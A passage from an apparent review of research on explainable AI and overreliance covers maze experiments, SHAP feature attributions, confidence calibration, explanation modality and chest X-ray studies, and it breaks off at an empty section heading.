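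In a third, exploratory experiment, the researchers made the AI's errors even easier to see. For one group, the line stopped where it hit a wall, and for another it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong recommendation, but this group had only 15 people, each of whom saw about three errors. A real system could rarely use this design, because software that can tell its route crosses a wall could simply reject the route. The result shows that people will overrule a system when they can see it is wrong, but designers still need a way to make errors visible without already knowing where they are.

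The fourth experiment varied the bonus for correct answers. Its 114 participants could earn one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the bonus was higher, and the highlighted route again reduced overreliance.

In the fifth study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only a recommendation for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate how many credits people would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They therefore seem to value explanations roughly in line with the effort saved, although the stakes were small, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

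The main weakness of these experiments is the task. Mazes are low-stakes puzzles that some participants enjoyed, each has one definite answer, and the explanations exposed every error. The researchers had first tried the same idea with a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia. The effects didn't appear large, and the researchers stopped early. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy, since many participants reported skimming the text for key words. That is plausible, but if researchers decide how much effort a task took only after seeing the result, they can make almost any result fit the account.

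It is also unclear how people weigh effort against benefit at work. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time for feature attributions on individual patients and wanted evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This preference is reasonable when checking each explanation takes time, because a person needs to read a validation report only once. But the report can't show which individual recommendations are wrong.

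If this account is right, the remedy is to find explanations that are much less work to check than the task is to do. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few such techniques and suggests that "maybe we need to build some".

### What an explanation can settle

An explanation that is easy to read doesn't help if the reader still can't tell whether the answer is right. The highlighted route is unusual because it lets the reader verify the recommendation, which is right if every step is legal. *In Search of Verifiability* compares this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The paper argues that explanations let a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that the person can use them to check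 the AI's answer.

Two examples in the paper show that highlighted text helps readers check some AI answers but not others. In the first, an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that confirms this. The reader can check the answer by reading that one sentence. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights phrases praising the special effects and the theme. The review does contain those phrases, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To find that out, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

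The same problem arises with mazes if the task is instead to find the closest of three exits. One highlighted route doesn't show that the routes to the other two are longer. The paper conjectures that people would need to see the shortest route to every exit.

A recommendation may still be right even if its explanation looks bad. A pharmacist who sees a bad explanation then has to judge the prescription from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no time. For predictions such as whether someone will reoffend, no explanation can establish in advance whether the prediction is correct.

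The paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies. By its classification, explanations allowed verification in only five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three people did as well with only recommendations and confidence scores. The theory matches the results almost perfectly, but this calls for some caution because the paper classified the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is often a matter of judgement. The list is a good summary of how the theory fits past experiments, but a proper test would classify the explanations before the results were known.

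In the pharmacist's example, the number of errors a check catches depends on how well the explanation supports verification. If reading the explanation exposes only half of the old tool's errors, a check saves 1 unit instead of 2. Since the check itself takes 1 unit, it is no longer clearly worth making. If the explanation exposes only a tenth of the errors, the check saves 0.2 units. People who skip such an explanation may have learned that it seldom contains what they need to know, so they are not necessarily lazy.

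### Hard because it is long, or hard because it is unclear

The maze experiments suggest that explanations help most on hard tasks, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw recommendations from an older type of text classifier, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted for or against its answer.

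The researchers measured *decision difficulty* by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if answers were spread evenly over all five. It would score 0.2 if 84% of people agreed, and 0.6 if 52% did. The analysis used 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66.

People accepted far more wrong recommendations on difficult biographies than on easy ones. On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose and may have reversed on the hardest biographies. The researchers had expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies and to increase overreliance on difficult ones.

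The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The effect of highlights changed significantly with difficulty for agreement with wrong recommendations (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each group with decisions made without AI, they found no significant differences between people with and without highlights. Fourteen biographies are also a small sample of the mistakes a classifier can make.

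The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work, but that work leads to a definite answer. An unclear biography is as short as a clear one, and more effort doesn't necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the explanation with. The pharmacist faces both kinds of difficulty. Checking fifteen medicines against one another for known interactions is laborious, and an explanation that names the two that clash saves her most of the work. But experienced colleagues may disagree about whether a frail patient can tolerate a full dose, and in that case a list of weighted factors gives her little to check.

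A simple account of effort doesn't easily explain the results for the easy biographies. If a task is already easy, an explanation saves little effort, and the easy mazes showed no effect. The biographies may differ because highlights on a clear biography can show the word that misled the classifier, and a reader who already favours the right answer can quickly dismiss it. The experiment didn't test this. If this is correct, explanations would be most useful for supervising large numbers of simple decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. Zhang and colleagues propose this application, but are less hopeful about medical diagnosis, where designers most want explanations to help.

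### Too much information, or none

If people skip explanations because reading them takes effort, longer explanations should lead to information overload. Each extra factor takes time to read, and beyond some point people stop reading or take in only the top of the list, as the clinicians did. But explanations can also fail for other reasons. *In Search of Verifiability* lists an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted apartment prices and saw how much each feature counted in a model. The person and the model together did not outperform both of them working separately. Overload could explain this result, but so could the lack of anything to verify, because the weight a model gives to floor area doesn't show whether a particular price is right. A shorter list would fix the overload but still wouldn't help people check the price.

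Bove and colleagues cite evidence that people find longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones. If the clinicians' behaviour is typical, people could be less likely to read a long explanation carefully but more likely to find it plausible at a glance.

If people ignore an explanation because it is too much work, they should behave as if it weren't there. Effort can therefore explain why so many explanations make no difference, but not why some do harm, as when people who saw charts about job applicants stayed closer to the AI's wrong scores.

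One possible answer comes from research on *placebic* explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no useful information. The term goes back to a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, in which people were more likely to let someone use a photocopier if the request included a reason, even if the reason was only that the person had to make copies. Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to a recommender system in 2019, and Vasconcelos and colleagues report that empty explanations raised trust in the system nearly as much as real ones. Nobody can use an empty explanation to check anything, so the added trust must come from the explanation's presence. This fits the worry of Schemmer and colleagues that people read any explanation as a sign of competence.

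The maze experiments found no such effect on reliance. The written directions were so laborious that they might have worked as a placebo, yet people who saw them accepted no more wrong recommendations than people who saw no directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions did not act as an extra signal of trust. But they had tried to keep trust out of the experiment by giving the AI no name or human traits, calling its recommendations "suggestions" and not revealing its accuracy. An unread explanation would have more opportunity to reassure people if it came from a commercial product with a name and advertised accuracy.

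## Why do people take numbers and charts for explanations?

An explanation with no useful content can reassure people because it looks like a reason. Numbers and charts do contain information, but people often mistake it for an explanation. A confidence score gives no reason for the AI's answer. A feature attribution looks much more like a reason, but it leaves out most of what people want to know when they ask why.

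### What 44% means

One clinician in the prescription study by Naiseh and colleagues said that "44% certainty in a diagnosis" was a good value. The researchers call this a false interpretation, which is correct if the score was for one of the tool's two possible answers, "confirm" and "reject". But the clinician spoke of a diagnosis, which can have many possible answers, and 44% might be a good score for one of them.

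With only two answers, the probabilities have to add up to 100%. A score of 44% for "confirm" would leave 56% for "reject", so the tool would be recommending the less likely answer. If it were choosing among ten diagnoses, a random guess would be right only 10% of the time, and 44% could be impressive. It would also matter how the remaining 56% was divided, as these invented cases show:

| Possible answers | Recommended answer | Strongest rival | How to read the 44% |
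|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 56% | The other answer is more likely |
| 10 | 44% | 42% | Almost a tie |
| 10 | 44% | About 6% | A clear favourite |

If the score is accurate, a diagnosis at 44% is more likely to be wrong than right, even when it scores well above the alternatives. A 44% chance may be enough for deciding which disease to test for first, but not for starting a dangerous treatment. If the clinician made a mistake, it was judging the number without knowing what to compare it with.

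### How a feature attribution adds up

Suppose a tool estimates that a patient has a 60% risk of a serious complication, and displays this breakdown. (The tool and all its figures are invented.)

| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Base risk | 30% |
| Blood test | +25 points |
| Age | +10 points |
| Smoking history (never smoked) | −5 points |
| Estimated risk | 60% |

The base risk is the tool's estimate before it uses any information about this patient, usually an average over many patients. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, used the same kind of display for loan applications. The base value was 32%, the share of loans in the data that had defaulted. One applicant had three or more dependants, which lowered the estimate by 7 points.

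Chromik and colleagues calculated the contributions with SHAP, a widely used program based on *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. To find the blood test's share, the method measures how much the prediction changes when the test result is added to the tool's inputs. The change can depend on which facts have already been added, so the method averages it over every order in which they could be added.

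This averaging hides a lot. Here are two invented tools that work differently but produce exactly the same breakdown:

| What the tool knows about the patient | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Age | 40% | 30% |
| Blood test | 55% | 45% |
| Age and blood test | 65% | 65% |
| Age, blood test and smoking history | 60% | 60% |

In Tool A, the blood test always adds 25 points and age always adds 10. In Tool B, age adds nothing on its own but 20 points once the blood result is included, so the breakdown shows the average, 10. The blood test adds 15 points if included before age and 35 if included after, for an average of 25. Smoking history takes off 5 points in both tools, whatever the order. Both tools therefore show the same breakdown, and a doctor reading it can't tell whether age matters for every patient or only for those with a certain blood result.

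The breakdown also doesn't show what is causing the patient's risk. The blood test adds 25 points because patients with similar results had more complications in the data the tool learned from. The result might be a symptom of an underlying disease, in which case a drug that improved the result could leave the risk unchanged.

The breakdown also doesn't show the doctor what to change. The 25 points for the blood test don't measure how much a better result would lower the estimate. Without the blood result, Tool B's estimate would fall from 60% to 25%, a drop of 35 points. To learn how a different result would change the estimate, the doctor would have to enter it and run the tool again, which is roughly what a counterfactual explanation does for her. That still wouldn't show her how treatment would change the patient's risk.

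Finally, the breakdown doesn't show that the 60% estimate is right. SHAP contributions always add up to the tool's output, whatever that output is. If a software fault raised the estimate to 90%, the contributions would add up to 90%. To test the estimate, the hospital would have to follow many patients with estimates near 60% and count how many had the complication.

The breakdown can still help the doctor by showing that the tool relied heavily on the blood test, so she can check whether the tool has the latest result. But the breakdown doesn't explain why the patient is at risk.

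In his review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller draws on social science research to argue that people who ask why something happened want to know its causes, and that probabilities alone seldom satisfy them. Chromik and colleagues quote his definition of explainability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". If Miller is right, a person who wants a cause but gets a statistic may supply the cause themselves, reading "+25" as "the blood result is making this patient ill". This is conjecture, but people do seem to read a lot into numbers.

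### Faith in numbers

For *The Who in XAI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues asked 179 people to imagine being stranded on another planet while robots fetched food for them across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Participants watched videos of three robots that made identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. The robots differed only in the text that appeared beside them:

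- The *reasons robot* gave a reason in plain language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- The *announcing robot* stated each move without a reason, as in "I will stand still".
- The *numbers robot* displayed five long decimal numbers without labels.

The numbers were *Q-values*, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The software behind all three robots chose the action with the highest value. Someone who knew this could work out which action the robot would choose, but not why that action had the highest value.

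Ninety-six participants were students on an undergraduate AI course who had already taken exams on this technique. The other 83 were online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed, and wrote down their reasons.

Overall, people ranked the reasons robot highest and the numbers robot last. This fits Miller's argument, since people usually preferred a reason when they could have one. The exception was intelligence. The AI students found the numbers robot harder to understand than the announcing robot but ranked it as more intelligent. People without an AI background preferred the announcing robot on the other four qualities but showed no clear preference between the two on intelligence.

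Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers", and the two groups' written comments suggest that they had different reasons for it. Many AI students took the numbers as a sign of a logical method and thought they could use them to find faults. One wrote that numbers are "concrete and objective" while language is not. A few worked out that the highest number marked the next move. But even they couldn't have used the numbers to find out why the robot had learned to rate a bad move highly, because Q-values don't contain that information.

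Some people without an AI background were impressed by the numbers because they couldn't understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Others associated numbers with precision and text with subjectivity.

The students were right that the numbers robot used an algorithm, but wrong to give it extra credit for this, because the same algorithm controlled all three robots. The evidence for the other group is weaker, because a lack of clear preference on intelligence doesn't show that numbers impressed most of them. The comments show how some participants reasoned, but not how common each view was. Participants didn't make decisions with the robots' help, so the experiment can't show whether faith in numbers leads to overreliance.

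*Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) uses this experiment as an example of an *explainability pitfall*, a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers didn't intend or expect. A *dark pattern*, by contrast, is a design meant to trick people. The same display could be either. The researchers included the Q-values in good faith as a baseline, but a company that knew about the effect could add impressive figures to its product to win trust.

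Ehsan and Riedl don't think good intentions excuse designers. They want designers to test explanations with people from different backgrounds, because pitfalls become visible only when people use an explanation. They also recommend training for both designers and users, and displays that prompt people to think, for instance by asking what would happen if some input were different. The robot experiment didn't test any of these proposals.

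### The illusion of understanding

A chart can also make people think they understand more than they do. Psychologists have found that people think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Some clinicians in the prescription study were similarly confident that they understood the tool, but couldn't answer questions about it.

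Chromik and colleagues tested for this illusion with their loan display, a table of 16 applications with shading to show how much each fact had raised or lowered the estimated risk of default. The model combined 100 decision trees, so nobody could have followed its workings directly. Participants had to work out how the model behaved in general, and they could load more applications or invent one and see the result.

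Forty people did this with a researcher present on a video call, and another 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. Between ratings, they wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how many they got right. The online group also gave a rating at the start, after seeing the model's predictions without explanations.

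| Average rating of own understanding | With researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions alone | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After using the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better, but after the test results they ended up rating their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanations. Ratings clearly fell among people who had to write an explanation with a researcher present, but not among those who worked alone and spent much less time on it.

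Participants had learned a little. On average, those with a researcher present answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group answered 2.66, while guessing would have given about 1.9.

Only some of this overconfidence can come from the explanations. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and the explanations added 0.42 points. People who learn that they got five or six out of eight questions wrong are also likely to lower their rating, with or without an explanation. The experiment had no group that took the same test without seeing explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to the illusion or to real understanding.

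The task was also hard to do with this display, because each row explains a single prediction and participants had to infer general rules from many rows. As with Tool A and Tool B, the contributions don't show how the inputs interact. A rating of 7 on the researchers' scale meant understanding possible interactions as well as the importance of each fact, so few people could have earned it.

Technical training may not protect people from this. Chromik and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues, who found that even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts in interpretability tools at face value. They did not use the charts effectively to find problems in the data or the model, though this is one of the tools' main purposes. The charts seemed to encourage quick judgements rather than analysis.

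### Clear charts and wrong conclusions

People also misread explanations that are entirely faithful to the model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues chose two simple types of model whose workings can be fully inspected, so that every explanation would be faithful. The models used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease.

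The 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four displays. For each display, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of the two could be settled from the display, so the correct answer to the other was always "cannot infer".

| Display | Right about what it showed | What it did not show |
|---|---|---|
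| Map of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% | Whether those two measurements matter most |
| Bar chart of each measurement's overall importance | 68% | Whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk |
| Counterfactual in words | 53% | Whether the measurements it mentions matter most |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% | The combined effect of several measurements |

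In the bar chart, a long bar for glucose means that the model relies heavily on glucose overall. It doesn't show whether higher glucose raises or lowers the predicted risk. Many people assumed a direction anyway, perhaps from what they already knew about diabetes. Their assumption may be true, but the chart isn't evidence for it.

Only 39% of participants recognized what the counterfactual left open, and significantly fewer did so for each of the other displays. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to over-interpret the displays they understand best, but the results only partly support this. People understood the map and the bar chart better than the counterfactual, and over-interpreted both more often. But the model itself was as hard to understand as the counterfactual, and people still over-interpreted it, at a rate not significantly different from that for the map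 and the bar chart.

People who understood more of what the displays showed weren't significantly worse at recognizing what the displays left out. The problem may therefore lie with particular displays rather than with understanding itself. Each comparison used only one type of statement per display, so some statements may have been more tempting than others.

When a display could settle a statement, people who answered correctly rated themselves more confident than those who didn't. When it couldn't, people who drew an unsupported conclusion rated themselves more confident than those who answered "cannot infer". This second difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model itself. A person's confidence in their reading of a chart is therefore a poor guide to whether they have read too much into it.

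*Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) suggests showing an explanation's limits on the screen. For example, a label might state that a description of the training data helps people judge what the data covers but can't verify individual predictions. Similarly, the invented risk breakdown could carry a note that the contributions describe the tool's estimate, not the causes of disease.

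Anik and Bunt haven't tested such labels, and there is some reason to doubt they would work. Xuan and colleagues placed a short description beside every display, and described the bar chart as showing how important each measurement was "overall". Many people still used it to draw conclusions about a measurement's effect on a single prediction. Stating directly what the chart doesn't show might work better, but only if people read the statement.

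### When a confidence score helps

Whether a confidence score counts as an explanation depends partly on the definition. It fails Miller's test because it gives no cause, but many lists of explanation classes include it, as did the literature review from which Naiseh and colleagues took their list. A practical argument for including it is that a pharmacist deciding whether to accept a recommendation wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and a good confidence score shows this directly. In the 2020 experiment on income prediction, confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust, whereas feature attributions did not.

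For this to work, the score has to be *well calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations with a score of 90% are right, and likewise for every other score. Suppose the pharmacist's tool gives a score of 90% to 100 prescriptions and 60% to another 100. If it is right on 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, it is perfectly calibrated. If it is right on only 70 of the first hundred and still 60 of the second, it is overconfident by 20 points on half the prescriptions, so the average gap between score and accuracy is 10 points. Engineers call this average gap the *expected calibration error*.

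A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for individual cases if it doesn't separate likely errors from likely successes. In the calibrated example, the tool is right on 150 of 200 prescriptions. If it displayed 75% every time, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but the score wouldn't help the pharmacist decide which prescriptions to check. With the example's more informative scores, she could check only the 100 prescriptions at 60%, which include 40 of the tool's 50 errors.

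*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026) studied what happens when confidence doesn't match correctness. In a two-step workflow, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five options, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles (50%), much better than the roughly 26% that people working alone had scored in a pilot study.

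Each recommendation had a high, medium or low confidence label. The researchers avoided percentages because people interpret them inconsistently, as the clinician's 44% also suggests. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium.

The confidence labels were accurate on eight puzzles, where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They were misleading on seven, and the other five had medium confidence. The AI's help raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were accurate, but by only 2 points, barely distinguishable from no gain, when they were misleading.

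The 20-point difference probably overstates what a calibrated score could achieve in practice. With a calibrated score of 90%, the answer is still wrong one time in ten, whereas the matching labels in this experiment were never wrong. The comparison is also between puzzles rather than systems, and everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

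The simplest explanation of the results is that people followed the labels. Fregosi and colleagues measured how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, relative to how often they kept it. The ratio was 0.46 when the labels were misleading and 0.14 when they matched. Splitting the results by high and low confidence gives the same two figures, because a label on wrong advice is misleading whenever it shows high confidence and matches whenever it shows low confidence. The opposite error was even more common. People who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it when right advice came with low confidence.

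Over the whole session, only 8 of the 15 high or low labels were right, little better than chance. People relied on them despite having little reason to. They rated the advice as slightly more useful when the labels matched its accuracy (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and the researchers suggest that people may have sensed the mismatches. But high confidence affected these ratings much more than calibration did.

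A misleading confidence score can sometimes improve people's decisions because they follow such scores so readily. In a 2022 paper cited by Fregosi and colleagues, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that exaggerating an AI's confidence can raise people's accuracy. This makes sense if the AI is better than the person and the person follows it too seldom. But the exaggeration also makes people more likely to accept the AI's errors, so Fregosi and colleagues warn against it in high-stakes work.

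A pharmacist who sees a score of 87% can't tell from the number whether it is well calibrated. To find out, the hospital would need to compare the tool's scores with how often its recommendations turn out to be right, using its own patients and checking groups such as children separately. It makes more sense to do this before the pharmacist sees any scores than to expect her to discover the problem from individual prescriptions.

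## How do the class, form and modality of an explanation interact?

A confidence score is only a number, but designers can present most explanations in many ways. The pharmacist's tool could show the weight of kidney function as a bar in a chart or describe it in a sentence, and the same goes for the counterfactual about a lower dose. The chart might suit one and the sentence the other. Two design choices *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. In this invented example, each figure is the number of errors a pharmacist catches out of 100 wrong recommendations:

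| | Sentence | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 40 | 55 |
| Counterfactual | 60 | 45 |

Sentences and charts both average 50, even though modality clearly matters. Attributions do better than counterfactuals when both are charts, but a researcher who tested only the attribution chart and the counterfactual sentence would find the counterfactual ahead by 5 and might credit its class. Researchers need to test all four combinations to find the interaction. Few experiments include that many, and most change several things at once.

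### Comparing classes

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, compared classes using the prescription-screening task. Their participants were 26 doctors and 15 pharmacists in the UK, who each judged ten fictional prescriptions. Everyone saw four classes of explanation, and a version with no explanation, once with a right recommendation and once with a wrong one. The full results are in Naiseh's doctoral thesis, *C-XAI* (2021):

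| Explanation | Correct decisions | Agreement with the AI | Rating for understandability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 50.0% | 1.99 |
| Local | 70.7% | 69.5% | 2.36 |
| Global | 72.0% | 70.7% | 2.15 |
| Example-based | 72.0% | 68.3% | 3.38 |
| Counterfactual | 73.2% | 69.5% | 3.65 |

Every class of explanation led to significantly more correct decisions than no explanation, but the best and worst classes differed by only two correct decisions out of 82.

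The averages also show that the gain came from practitioners following more of the right recommendations, which made up half the total. They followed 90% to 93% of these with explanations, compared with about 60% without. No class of explanation helped them catch more errors. They followed 46% to 49% of the wrong recommendations with explanations and about 40% without, though chance could explain the difference.

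The practitioners' ratings followed a different pattern from their decisions. They found counterfactuals and examples far easier to understand than local or global explanations, and rated the AI most competent when it gave counterfactuals. In interviews with 16 of them, one asked what it meant for a patient's age to have "35% influence on the AI decision". Another liked the examples because clinicians also reason that way, but thought they could only support a proper explanation, not serve as one.

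In a second comparison, counterfactuals were the hardest to understand. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 online participants to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence score and its overall accuracy. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation: three similar applications, a feature attribution, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals. The accuracy shown was 83%, which came from test data, but the researchers chose the eight cases so that the AI was right on only five.

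The researchers had predicted that feature attributions would produce the most accurate decisions. The result had a p-value of 0.035, above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The p-value for counterfactuals was lower, at 0.015, but still above the threshold.

Counterfactuals looked better in an exploratory analysis that separated right recommendations from wrong ones. They multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right. These figures fit better with people rejecting more wrong recommendations than with the rise in agreement with right ones, to which Cau and Spano give more weight. The baseline was the group without AI, so the figures mix the effect of the counterfactuals with that of the recommendation itself.

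### Why the results on counterfactuals disagree

The two experiments presented counterfactuals in very different forms. In the prescription study, a typical counterfactual was a short statement that changed a single value. For example, the tool rejected a prescription because the platelet count was 60, and would have confirmed it at 75 or above. In the loan study, participants saw a table with three altered versions of an application that had eleven attributes, with the changed values highlighted. They had to compare the versions and work out which changes mattered. The difference in ratings may therefore have more to do with the form of the explanations than with their class.

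The readers also differed in experience. The clinicians used decision-support tools often and knew what a platelet count was, while the loan participants rated their experience with such decisions at 1.83 out of 5. Familiarity probably matters even when the form is simple, since the lay people who saw four displays about disease risk also had trouble with a counterfactual in plain words.

A doctor worked with the researchers on the prescription scenarios, whereas software generated the loan counterfactuals. Even so, some clinicians objected that a counterfactual changed one blood value but left out what else would have to change with it. In a real patient, one value rarely changes alone, so a patient with only that value altered might be medically impossible. Changing several values together could avoid this problem but would make the counterfactual harder to read.

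As with the photographs of food, people's ratings of explanations were a poor predictor of how well they decided with them. Clinicians rated counterfactuals well above local explanations but decided about equally well with both. Participants in the loan study rated counterfactuals below feature attributions but, if anything, decided better with counterfactuals.

### Text, charts and speech

Psychologists who study learning have reason to expect modality to matter. According to *cognitive load theory*, working memory is limited, but people can take in more when material uses both sight and hearing. A picture should therefore work better with speech than with written text, because the eyes have to process only the picture.

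Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, tested five kinds of presentation with 375 people. Each participant rated the credibility of four claims from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 to 100. Those with AI help received from the system the probability that the claim was true, the number of web articles supporting or opposing it, and the average credibility of the articles' sources. An answer counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale.

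| Modality | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

Charts alone did not do significantly better than no AI. Adding text or speech helped, but the combinations did no better than text or speech alone, so the charts seem to have contributed little. Speech did well, as the theory would suggest, but it did just as well without a visual. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

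These results measure how far each modality persuaded people, not how well it supported their judgement. The system's assessment was always right, so anyone who copied it scored well. Participants learned to agree with it, as accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first claim to 63.2% on the fourth. If speech makes people more compliant, it would score highest in this experiment but do the most harm when the system is wrong.

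The content also varied slightly between formats. The text and the recording began with the system's verdict in words, such as "somewhat credible", while the charts showed only the figures, so people who saw charts had to turn a percentage into a verdict themselves. Some of the advantage of text and speech may come from that stated verdict.

Earlier work gives some support to the idea that people prefer pictures but do better with words. Robbemond and colleagues cite an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which participants had to identify how long a news article would take to read. Participants preferred graphical explanations but were more accurate with textual ones. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, doctors reading chest X-rays preferred textual explanations but did not do better with them.

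### Text and saliency maps on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues studied how explanations work when both the AI and its explanations can be wrong. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 with no explanation, 20 with text, 20 with a saliency map and 20 with both. For every image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. The researchers randomized the order of the conditions and told participants that each one used a different AI model.

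Over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared only when the researchers separated the AI's correct findings from its incorrect ones. When the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with maps alone and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Text alone therefore made people more likely to accept the AI's errors, and adding a map removed this effect. Participants with text alone agreed with the AI on 67.3% of images, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

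The researchers then split the explanations into a better and a worse half, according to the radiologists' ratings of their factual correctness. Combined with whether the AI's finding was right, this gives the four cases from the start of the report:

| Case | AI finding | Explanation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | In the example, explanations helped participants spot the error |
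| Confusing | Right | Poor | Aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) | Text did better than maps by 6.6 points and better than both together by 5.7 |
| Misleading | Wrong | Good | Bleeding in the lungs | With text, participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the error than with no explanation |
| Convincing | Right | Good | Pneumonia | Participants most often called the finding "definitely present" |

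In both the confusing and misleading cases, people given text explanations tended to agree with the AI, even when the explanation was poor. Text looked harmless on average because the gains from agreeing with right findings offset the losses from agreeing with wrong ones.

People who saw maps responded more to the quality of the explanation. In the confusing and misleading cases, where the explanation pointed the wrong way, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Maps and text together lowered it by 3.9 points, though this drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

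The combination did best when explanation quality matched the finding, as in the revealing and convincing cases. The published differences imply these rates of correct answers:

| | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Without text | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| With text | 76.5% | 83.6% |

A map added 1.8 points when there was no text, but 7.1 points when there was. If the two effects had been additive, the combination would have reached about 78%. The two modalities therefore interact, as in the invented example. The exact size of the interaction is uncertain, because Kayser and colleagues also report a gain of 4.3 points for what appears to be both explanations compared with none, while these figures give 6.3. The gain from the combination in matching cases is still their most robust result. It remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while some of the other effects did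 not.

It is less clear why a map should make text safer. One possibility, which the experiment did not test, is that the map lets the reader check the location given in the text. If the text describes a shadow at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right lung, the reader can see that something is wrong, which neither explanation would reveal alone. Kayser and colleagues suspect that text persuades because it sounds assertive and human. The language component also received the AI's finding before it generated the text, so the text was bound to support that finding.

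Participants did not notice any of this. On average, they ranked text first and maps last, below no explanation. They guessed that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made every suggestion. Explanations also slowed decisions, which took an average of 36.0 seconds without one, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, so showing a map alongside text added only 0.3 seconds.

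### Length, layout and interactivity

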